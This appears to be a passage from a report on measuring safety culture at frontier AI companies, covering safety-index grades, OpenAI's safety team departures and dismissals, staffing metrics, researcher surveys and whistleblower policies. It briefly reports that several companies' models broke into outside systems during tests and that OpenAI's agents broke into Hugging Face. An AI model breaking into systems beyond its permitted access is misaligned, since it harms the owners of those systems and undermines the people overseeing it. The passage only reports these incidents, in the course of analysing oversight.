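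### Do the grades predict incidents?

The index's published method does not include checking its grades against later incidents, and SaferAI leaves comparing commitments with actual practice to future research. The predictive validity of both is therefore unknown.

When the letter grades in the index's table are converted to numbers, the correlation between the nine companies' grades for safety frameworks and for current harms is about 0.7. This is weak evidence that policies reflect behaviour. With so few companies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The reviewers also knew which company they were grading, so a good general impression could have raised both grades. The two grades describe the same period, so the correlation doesn't test whether one predicts the other.

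A proper test would compare grades from an earlier edition, such as the first in November 2024, with what happened afterwards. Simply counting known incidents would be misleading. The four companies with the highest grades in 2026 all acknowledged that year that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, so a count would make good grades look like a warning sign. But these companies also build some of the most capable models and disclose more than most of the others. A longer list of incidents may partly reflect greater openness, as it did for the hospital units that reported the most medication errors.

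Researchers could reduce this problem by counting only incidents that would become public whatever the company did, such as harms that lead to court judgments, and by adjusting for how many people use each company's products. They should also leave out the domain on current harms because it includes past incidents, so using it would mean partly predicting a company's future record from its past one.

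The small number of companies is harder to overcome. With nine companies, a correlation must be about 0.67 or stronger to be statistically significant. The staff survey at US nuclear plants had a correlation of only −0.27 with the next year's shutdowns, and detecting it took 63 plants. Combining several editions of the index would help only a little, because most of the same companies appear each time.

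Grading individual model releases would provide many more cases. For each release, an auditor could record whether the company finished its promised tests before launch and whether outsiders found a serious fault within the next six months.

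## Safety hiring and departures at OpenAI and its competitors

Safety researchers cost money, so a company's staffing seems a more reliable indicator of its safety culture than its policies are. OpenAI is a well-documented case. Between 2023 and 2026 it promised a large amount of computing power to safety research, closed or reorganised several safety teams, and lost or dismissed many of their members. Critics take this as evidence of a poor safety culture, while OpenAI has given other explanations for most of these events.

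### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It promised this research 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The promise mattered because researchers can run few experiments without large numbers of specialised chips to train and test models.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its total budget never came close to 20%. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

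The promise was too vague for anyone to audit. ConductAtlas, a website that analyses company policies, notes that OpenAI did not define how to measure computing power, what period the promise covered or how anyone could verify it. Quartz reported that one person told Fortune it was unclear whether the team should get 20% or 5% a year for four years. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described the 20% as a commitment to AI safety, without mentioning Superalignment, so work by other teams might also count.

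The percentage also depends on how much computing power the company uses in total. Suppose a company has secured 100 units and promises 20 of them over four years, or 5 a year. If it later uses 300 units a year, those 5 units are only 1.7% of its annual use. The reported 1–2% is therefore consistent with the weakest reading of the promise, though probably not with what most people understood by "20%".

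The refused requests may be better evidence than the percentage, since in each case the team wanted chips and OpenAI's leaders decided against providing them. But TechBriefly (2026) reported that OpenAI had also denied or scaled back funding for researchers on projects other than language models, and that the teams behind its image and video generators were short of resources. Showing that safety in particular had low priority would require comparing refusal rates across teams.

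### The end of Superalignment

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into its wider research. Leike wrote that safety culture had taken a back seat to products and urged his former colleagues to "ship" a change of culture, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Sutskever seemed to suggest that he was not leaving over safety, according to Fortune (2024), a difference that a count of safety departures would not capture.

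Fortune (2024) reported that Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic that year. Their moves made OpenAI's safety staff smaller and Anthropic's larger but did not change how many people in the industry worked on safety.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence in the company. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 remained by August. OpenAI did not comment on the count. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, but readers could check much of his claim because Fortune named eight of the people who had left, in addition to him, Sutskever and Leike.

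### Later reorganisations

OpenAI dissolved another group, AGI Readiness, in late 2024. In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam resigned that July, a few days before news broke that the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was also leaving, according to Gizmodo.

Heidecke left after OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose job expanded to vice-president of research and safety. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Chief research officer Mark Chen explained the change in a memo seen by WIRED, writing that the demands on safety kept growing because OpenAI was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles.

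The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The dispute is partly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Calcalist reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the arrangement would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

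Brockman's argument has some merit. In a good safety culture everyone takes responsibility for safety, so a company that leaves it to a separate department may have failed to integrate it. If models take weeks to train instead of months, safety staff outside the training team may also learn about problems too late. But Chen's memo suggests that safety staff have to work around the release schedule, whereas a company with a strong safety culture would sometimes change the schedule for safety reasons. Constantin also points out that no single team now has the whole picture, a weakness NASA also had before the Challenger accident.

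Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern that also occurred at Meta and Google. Executives support a safety or ethics team at first, then lose interest and gradually cut its funding. When employees complain publicly, the company dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. A company that had really integrated safety would make the same announcement, so outsiders need to look at the work itself, such as whether the company ran more or fewer safety tests per model after the change and how often a test result led it to alter a model.

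The limited evidence from after OpenAI's July changes is mixed. OpenAI's safety staff kept some influence, since in September the company held back a model that Jain said did not meet its safety standards. Within a few weeks, however, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, and another safety employee had publicly resigned.

### Disputed dismissals

In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. The same week, an OpenAI researcher resigned over plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week.

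On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that they broke its policies (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), all three had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

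A week later, the researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter. They wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI replied that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

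Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) noted that when the dismissals became public, OpenAI had not disclosed what information the researchers had allegedly shared or with whom. Achiam, by then a former employee, called this the crucial question. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step.

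A similar dispute followed OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing sensitive details, which he called "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, OpenAI reportedly objected to a line in it about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027–2028. Aschenbrenner said the company also told him a security memo was a major reason for firing him.

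OpenAI could be right about the rules in all these cases and still apply them more strictly to critics. An independent reviewer with access to its personnel records could check whether OpenAI had also dismissed employees who shared similar information for ordinary reasons, such as getting advice on an experiment.

If safety staff now believe they could lose their jobs for talking to outside experts, they will probably consult them less, even if OpenAI's reasons were sound.

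### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. He also led the drafting of its current safety framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

Robinson argued that the problem at OpenAI was its culture, not just particular rules. OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's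 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that he did not stay to push for this because he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He added that the company was strengthening the security of its test environments, improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators.

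Many online commenters doubted Robinson's motives. Some wanted people who resign for reasons of conscience to disclose how much company stock they own and have sold, and others suspected a publicity effort for OpenAI's stock market listing. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said that he alone decided to speak out. One of his defenders replied that people without money cannot afford to be candid, and that having money does not make a person's statements false.

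Robinson wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. He could easily have missed a few such colleagues at a company with thousands of employees, but OpenAI could count them from its hiring records. The share of safety staff with this kind of experience would be a useful indicator, because a company can't create that experience by changing job titles.

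### Why headcount is hard to read

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in just over a year (Willison, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*). When a company grows this fast, its safety team can add people and still become a smaller share of the staff.

In this invented example, four companies each start with 1,000 employees, 50 of whom work full-time on safety. Each company then grows to 3,000.

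| Company | What it does | Staff it calls "safety" | Share of staff | Full-time equivalents of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hires 40 more safety researchers | 90 | 3.0% | 90 |
| B | Relabels 150 staff who check product quality | 200 | 6.7% | 50 |
| C | Closes the team; many engineers take on safety work | 0 | 0% | 120 |
| D | Closes the team; few engineers take on safety work | 0 | 0% | 30 |

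Company B reports the most safety staff but does no more safety work than before. Companies C and D both report no safety staff, although C does four times as much safety work as D. When a company closes a safety team, critics tend to assume it is like D, while the company presents itself as being like C. Time records could show which description is accurate if staff filled them in honestly.

Even Company A's safety team has grown more slowly than the staff whose work it oversees. The team grew by 80%, to 90 people, while the rest of the staff grew from 950 to 2,910. Whether 90 people are enough depends on how many models the company trains and how dangerous they are.

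AI agents make headcount even less informative. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agents for every workday of a human researcher. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers work on safety. If the company uses agents at OpenAI's overall rate but each safety researcher gets only one agent workday per day, safety accounts for 3% of all human and agent workdays, despite having 10% of the researchers. This is only a rough guide to effort, because an agent's workday may be worth more or less than a person's.

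Anthropic reports that it had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. This is a total, so it cannot be compared with OpenAI's ratio. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies report such data voluntarily, sporadically and by their own metrics.

Safety staffing is also hard to compare across companies. The Future of Life Institute's index relied heavily on its survey for information about safety teams, and each company decides for itself who belongs to one. One company might include staff who moderate content or defend against hackers, while another counts only those who study catastrophic risks. To compare OpenAI with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, someone would have to apply one list of tasks to all three and count the hours their staff spend on each task.

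Anthropic discloses enough to estimate what share of its monitoring flags people review. Its automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, or 0.05%. Most flags are probably false alarms, and other AI systems filter them first. Even so, this ratio is a better measure of human oversight than the size of the safety team, because hiring would change it only if the new staff reviewed flags.

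### What departures can show

A safety researcher may leave because the company neglects safety or because a competitor offers a better job. Public criticism from former employees can also be a good sign, since it is more likely where people feel free to speak. A count of departures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but other data could.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
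|---|---|
| Poor safety culture | Safety staff leave faster than similar colleagues, and many describe the same overruled warnings in confidential interviews |
| Better offers | Researchers with similar skills leave just as fast, mostly for higher pay or more senior jobs |
| Freedom to criticise | Leavers speak publicly without a legal or financial threat, and current staff also raise concerns openly |
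| General upheaval | Departures rise across the company at about the same time |

OpenAI has had a lot of general turnover in its leadership. In September 2024, its chief technology officer, chief research officer and a vice-president of research all announced on the same day that they were leaving. The chief executive, Sam Altman, called the changes amicable and uncoordinated, and described the leaders' jobs as "relentless", according to Fortune (2024). In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed wider executive changes together with the exits of four senior people who had worked on safety or ethics.

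French-Owen's figures allow a rough estimate of ordinary turnover at OpenAI. The company had about 1,000 employees when he arrived and 3,000 when he left, and by then he had been there longer than about 70% of the staff. That suggests about 900 of the 3,000 had joined before him, so about one in ten of the employees who were there when he arrived had left in a little over a year. All these numbers are rounded, so the true rate could easily be twice as high.

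By Kokotajlo's count, the group working on artificial general intelligence safety shrank from 30 to 16, a loss of 47%. Even if a quarter of all OpenAI employees had left over the same period, the chance of a random group of 30 losing at least 14 people would be less than 1%. The periods differed, though, and the 14 departures were not independent, because people often follow a respected leader out. The comparison is decent evidence that something specific to safety staff drove the 2024 departures, but it doesn't establish whether that was neglect of safety, Anthropic's job offers or the loss of Sutskever and Leike.

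A departing employee's next job is also ambiguous evidence. Leike moved to a competitor and publicly criticised OpenAI's safety culture, so the first two explanations could both apply. It would help to know whether safety staff turned down higher pay to leave, or took jobs at organisations that don't develop AI models. Jacob Coxon, for example, worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic before quitting and accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives".

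OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, a practice that became public in 2024. OpenAI later said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, whatever they had signed. But Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, noted that as of July 2025 the company had not given up the power to stop former staff from selling their shares. This could still discourage criticism, since shares are of little use to an owner who can't sell them. The silence of people who left before 2024 is therefore weak evidence that they were content. Public criticism may also have become more common since then partly because speaking became less risky.

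Exit interviews could fill some of the gaps, but employees who want a good reference have a reason to be polite to the company's interviewers. An outside organisation could instead ask everyone who leaves the same questions, whether or not they worked on safety, and publish only the totals. It might ask whether they had ever advised delaying a project for safety reasons and what happened next.

### Ranking the staffing measures

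Some staffing measures are much easier to fake than others. The table runs from the easiest to the hardest.

| Measure | How a company could improve it without becoming safer | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Job titles | Rename existing jobs or create a senior post with no staff | What the person did before and after the change |
| Headcount | Use a broader definition of safety | Hours spent on a fixed list of tasks |
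| Computing power delivered | Count product work as safety, or supply obsolete chips | Usage logs, type of chip and purpose of each experiment |
| Authority to stop a release | Grant it on paper and overrule anyone who uses it | Records of objections and what happened to each release |

Job advertisements belong near the top of the table, because a company can advertise a post and never fill it. Headcount costs more to raise honestly, but salaries are a small expense for a company that spends billions on chips. Computing power is a better test because safety experiments compete for it with the training of new products. Its main weakness is that some research, such as improving human feedback, makes models both safer and easier to sell, so an auditor should report the computing power used for such research separately.

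Authority is the hardest to fake, if auditors look at how people have used it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, senior people and committees still decide whether to proceed with a model, including chief executives, chief scientists and the officers responsible for safety frameworks. Chief executives also answer for revenue, so their approval does not show that anyone whose main job is safety could have stopped a release.

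Suppose a head of safety formally objects to 10 of a company's 40 releases in a year. The company fixes the problem or delays the release in eight cases and goes ahead unchanged in two. An auditor would report these numbers and describe the two releases that went ahead unchanged. If the head of safety had made no objections all year, the auditor would need to find out whether the models were safe or the staff had learned that objecting was pointless.

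## Surveys of AI researchers and channels for raising concerns

Asking staff is the obvious way to find out whether they think objecting is pointless. Researchers have surveyed thousands of people who work on AI, but mostly about their views, such as how large the risks are or how much attention safety deserves. AI companies publish little evidence on what people do when a concern comes up at work.

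### What conference authors said in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. They emailed 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. One in ten respondents won a $250 gift card.

Of the respondents, 68% thought AI safety, broadly defined, should have a higher priority, and 59% supported pre-publication review for "work that has some chance of adverse impact". While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said this about the trained model.

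These percentages describe only the people who answered. The 68% is about 356 people, or 12% of those contacted, and researchers who care about safety may have been more willing to spend 17 minutes on such a survey.

Respondents also rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage issues such as surveillance and failures of critical AI systems. Each person scored five issues, drawn at random from a list of 13, on a scale from 0 to 3. Almost every issue averaged about 2.5. Nuclear workers gave similarly uniform answers about their personal responsibility for safety, and those answers predicted little. The question also asks what companies and governments should do, so even a careless researcher could truthfully give every issue a 3.

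The questions about weapons were closer to measuring behaviour. If their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. But saying this in a survey carries none of the financial risk that can come with actually leaving. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

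A rough test of the 31% figure would be to count how many researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta resigned or protested as their companies dropped bans on military work. The Future of Life Institute reports that all four did so gradually between 2024 and 2026. The test would be imperfect because military work often doesn't involve autonomous weapons.

### How wording changes the answers

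AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about safety several times since 2016. In 2023 it got answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues, about 15% of those it contacted. About 70% thought society should give safety research more priority than it did at the time, up from 49% in 2016. Respondents were comparing the ideal priority with the current one, so if their view of the ideal had stayed the same, the share should have fallen as safety research grew. It rose instead, so opinions probably shifted, unless different kinds of people answered.

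Researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, one group of respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Another group was asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10%, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one.

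Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Some researchers suspect that the effective altruism movement, parts of which campaign on existential risk, influenced how the survey framed its questions. The 5% and 10% figures confirm that framing affects the answers, but AI Impacts itself tried several wordings and published the results of each.

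Open questions suggest fewer answers to respondents than lists of issues do. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted researchers' own descriptions of their concerns by topic. The most common topic, malicious use, had a frequency of only 10.6% among 3,718 responses, and the article concludes that most researchers were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. But people mention what comes to mind first, and a researcher who writes about fraud may also worry about losing control of AI. A list of issues would probably have produced high ratings for both, as one did in 2019.

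Beliefs about risk are a poor guide to how much weight someone gives to safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that one prominent researcher puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while another puts it at effectively zero. These estimates don't show how carefully either researcher tests models.

### From opinions to conduct

In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of respondents agreed that safety deserves more priority, but agreeing does not show who they think should do the work or what they would give up for it. In 2020, only 0.5% of papers at ten leading AI conferences were about safety. The respondents who agreed may still have been sincere, since many probably had no funding for safety research or wanted specialists to do it.

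The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes a study in which workplace culture prevented engineers from acting on risks they understood. The researchers plan to test this with a larger survey. If they are right, engineers' opinions could become more favourable to safety for years without changing what companies build. A new manager who started acting on warnings could also improve a workplace without changing anyone's opinions.

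### Surveys inside frontier AI companies

A safety climate survey asks employees how their own workplace treats safety, so it should be more informative than a survey of opinions about AI. The Future of Life Institute considers it best practice for a company to have at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". As of 3 June 2026, the Institute had found no such survey at any of the nine companies in its index. Some may have run one and kept the results private.

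A company could also easily pass the 70% threshold even if every one of its safety researchers was afraid to speak. If 50 of its 1,000 employees work on safety, the other 950 could bring agreement to 95% on their own. The company would need to report safety staff's answers separately, as long as the group is large enough to keep individual answers anonymous.

Regular surveys should be practical. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) lists staff surveys among the most straightforward ways for companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up capabilities research. These surveys would ask employees how much more productive AI makes them, and a company could easily add a few questions about safety. However, employees may be less candid about ignored warnings than about time saved. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations design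 the surveys, and that companies share sensitive data only with selected parties such as auditors.

Without published surveys, outsiders depend on employees who talk to journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who warned that AI's power was outgrowing human control dangerously fast. These sources may know things that a survey of conference authors could not reveal. But worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter, so the interviews can't show how common their view is.

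The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders who want to raise concerns, has set up an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core version takes five minutes and covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and the channels available. Respondents do not have to name their employer, and AIWI promises not to rank companies, which removes one reason to exaggerate or protect an employer.

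Such strong anonymity makes it harder to check who is answering. AIWI relies on targeted recruitment, searches for inconsistent answers, and includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. These checks might keep out pranksters, but AIWI has no staff lists from which to draw a random sample. Its survey could therefore show what stops people from speaking up, but not the percentage of employees affected.

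### The claim that 82% stayed silent

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, that made news in October 2026. In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said it had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

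Unlike most of the questions above, this one is about something people did, which is an advantage. But it combines three kinds of concern. An engineer who failed to correct an inflated accuracy figure in a sales presentation would count towards the 82% who, according to the article's headline, "Stay Quiet on Safety". So would someone who raised ten concerns and withheld one.

The percentages do not show who these AI workers were or how the agency found them, and this could change the result greatly. Suppose 500 of 1,000 AI workers have stayed silent. If 45% of them and 10% of the others answer a survey, 225 of the 275 respondents, or 82%, will have stayed silent.

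A marketing agency also benefits when journalists repeat a dramatic number, which is a reason to check the survey but not to assume it is wrong. The survey is evidence that some people in AI say they have withheld concerns because they feared for their careers. Estimating what share of AI workers have done so would require a documented random sample with a high response rate, and estimating the share at frontier AI companies would require a separate sample.

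### The EU's signs of a healthy risk culture

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Measure 8.3 of its safety and security chapter asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture and gives seven examples of signs that a company has one. The code uses "systemic risks" to mean large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

| Sign in the code | What outsiders could check |
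|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Only what leaders say in public |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Very little without interviews or minutes of meetings |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus rules and reporting lines, if the company publishes them |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | The questions, response rate and results, if published |
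| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Numbers of reports and their outcomes, if published |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | Whether the policy is on the company's website |
| The company does not retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks | Court and tribunal records, which cover only disputes that got that far |

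Of the seven signs, outsiders can fully check only part of the sixth, and a company could satisfy that part in an afternoon. The fourth and fifth would be much better evidence, but companies would have to release the data. The code also lists the signs only as examples, so a company can claim to have a healthy culture without running a survey.

A regulator could ask for information that isn't public. It should ask for the survey questions and not just a summary, because "comfortable raising concerns" could refer to concerns unrelated to safety.

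### Whistleblowing policies

Whistleblowing policies set out what employees can report, to whom, and how the company will protect them. When AIWI began campaigning for more openness, five of the six AI companies it looked at did not publish theirs, according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found public policies at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at the other seven companies in its index.

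The index has three indicators on whistleblowing. The first is how much of a company's whistleblowing policy is public. The second is the policy's quality, which the institute scored from 0 to 10 on 29 items. The third is the company's reporting culture and track record, including retaliation cases, gagging agreements and leaks. The table gives the quality scores of the four highest-scoring companies.

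| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

xAI averaged 1.0 and the other four companies 0.5 or less. A zero can mean only that the institute found no information. Conversely, Google scored almost as high as Anthropic largely because of what it had told the institute in a survey, although outsiders cannot read its policy.

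No company scored above zero for measuring whether its whistleblowing system works, for example by tracking outcomes, appeals and retaliation. Large companies can publish such data; the Future of Life Institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens release whistleblowing statistics every year. These statistics would also be more informative than the policies, because a company can have an excellent policy even if nobody trusts the channel.

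Many employees interviewed by AIWI did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system, and one said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another did not expect to be fired for using official channels but did expect "subtle, indirect consequences". A policy that prohibits only dismissal and demotion would not reassure this person.

A company's survey answers also need checking against its explanations. The Future of Life Institute asked whether policies protect employees who go to outsiders, such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the strongest answer, "Full", but its note mentions only government agencies that enforce laws or regulations. The institute gave OpenAI 5 out of 10 for protecting disclosures to the public. OpenAI's answer about who is protected from retaliation also left out former employees,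 although the disputes over its departure agreements showed that they may have many concerns to raise.

### Meta's policy and its enforcement

Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it has a comprehensive whistleblower policy, which is private but summarised in its public code of conduct. It was also developing a process for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its safety framework. Reports would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer, among others. Meta scored zero on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, so an employee who disagreed with one of that officer's decisions might hesitate to use the process.

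Meta scored 10 for prohibiting specific forms of retaliation, but zero on another measure because it does not state that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety reports. This matters because the company has enforced such an agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly Facebook's director of global public policy, published a memoir about her time there. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting it or disparaging the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

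Meta could enforce the agreement without violating its whistleblower policy because the memoir was not a report through an internal safety channel. But employees considering speaking publicly about AI will probably pay more attention to the fines than to the policy. Anthropic, by contrast, publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024.

### What recorded cases can show

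The third indicator, on track records, comes closest to measuring conduct, but it mixes very different cases. Google's entry includes a sales employee who said the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct. A judge dismissed all her claims. Counting allegations would give this case the same weight as a proven dismissal for an AI safety warning, and make large companies look worse because they have more employees.

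DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no recorded cases. Their employees may have had nothing to report or been too frightened to report concerns, or journalists may have paid less attention to these companies.

AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised AI safety concerns through journalists. The institute's index treats leaks as a bad sign, because employees who trust internal channels should have less reason to go to the press. That is reasonable, but a company could also stop leaks by threatening its staff. Leaks would be easier to interpret if investigators knew whether each source had tried an internal channel first.

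### California's SB 53

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements silenced them. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

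California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also protects reports that a developer has violated the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

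The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger by accident may have to rely on other laws. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite OpenAI's disputed dismissal of a safety executive and argue that this difficulty discourages everyone still at the company.

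The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic publicly endorsed one such bill, SB 53, in September 2025.

From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised annual totals of the employee reports that the office has reviewed. As with error reports in hospitals, a rise in these totals could mean that there are more problems or that people are more willing to report them. The totals will also leave out concerns that employees raised only internally. They would be much more useful if companies also published how many internal reports they received, how many they confirmed and what they changed.

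### Six questions about events

A survey of AI researchers could ask about recent events instead of opinions. The six draft questions below would work in both universities and companies.

1. *In the past year, did you think that something your team was working on could seriously harm people?* A "yes" is neither good nor bad, since it could reflect dangerous work or an attentive researcher. The question identifies people who had a concern to raise, which gives the next question a denominator. The word "seriously" excludes most of the minor accuracy problems that the 82% may include.

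2. *Think of the most recent time. Whom did you tell?* The options would include nobody, a colleague, a supervisor, a safety or ethics team, an anonymous channel and someone outside the organisation. Asking about the most recent time stops respondents from choosing their most dramatic story. A list of people also suits a doctoral student, who may have no "management" in the usual sense.

3. *What happened within three months of your telling them?* Respondents could say that the team changed its data, methods, tests or release, changed only how it described the work, explained why no change was necessary, or did nothing. This separates substantive changes from rhetorical ones. The option for an explanation matters because some concerns are unfounded, as many ethics flags are.

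4. *In the past year, did your team delay, restrict or cancel an experiment, paper or release that could otherwise have gone ahead, because it might cause harm?* The phrase "could otherwise have gone ahead" excludes ordinary delays. This question can also reveal abandoned projects, which leave no paper for anyone to count.

5. *In the past year, did your team skip or shorten a planned safety test to meet a deadline?* This is a direct case of safety conflicting with speed. It asks about the team because people may not admit to doing it themselves. "We had no planned tests" must be a separate answer, or the least careful teams would look perfect.

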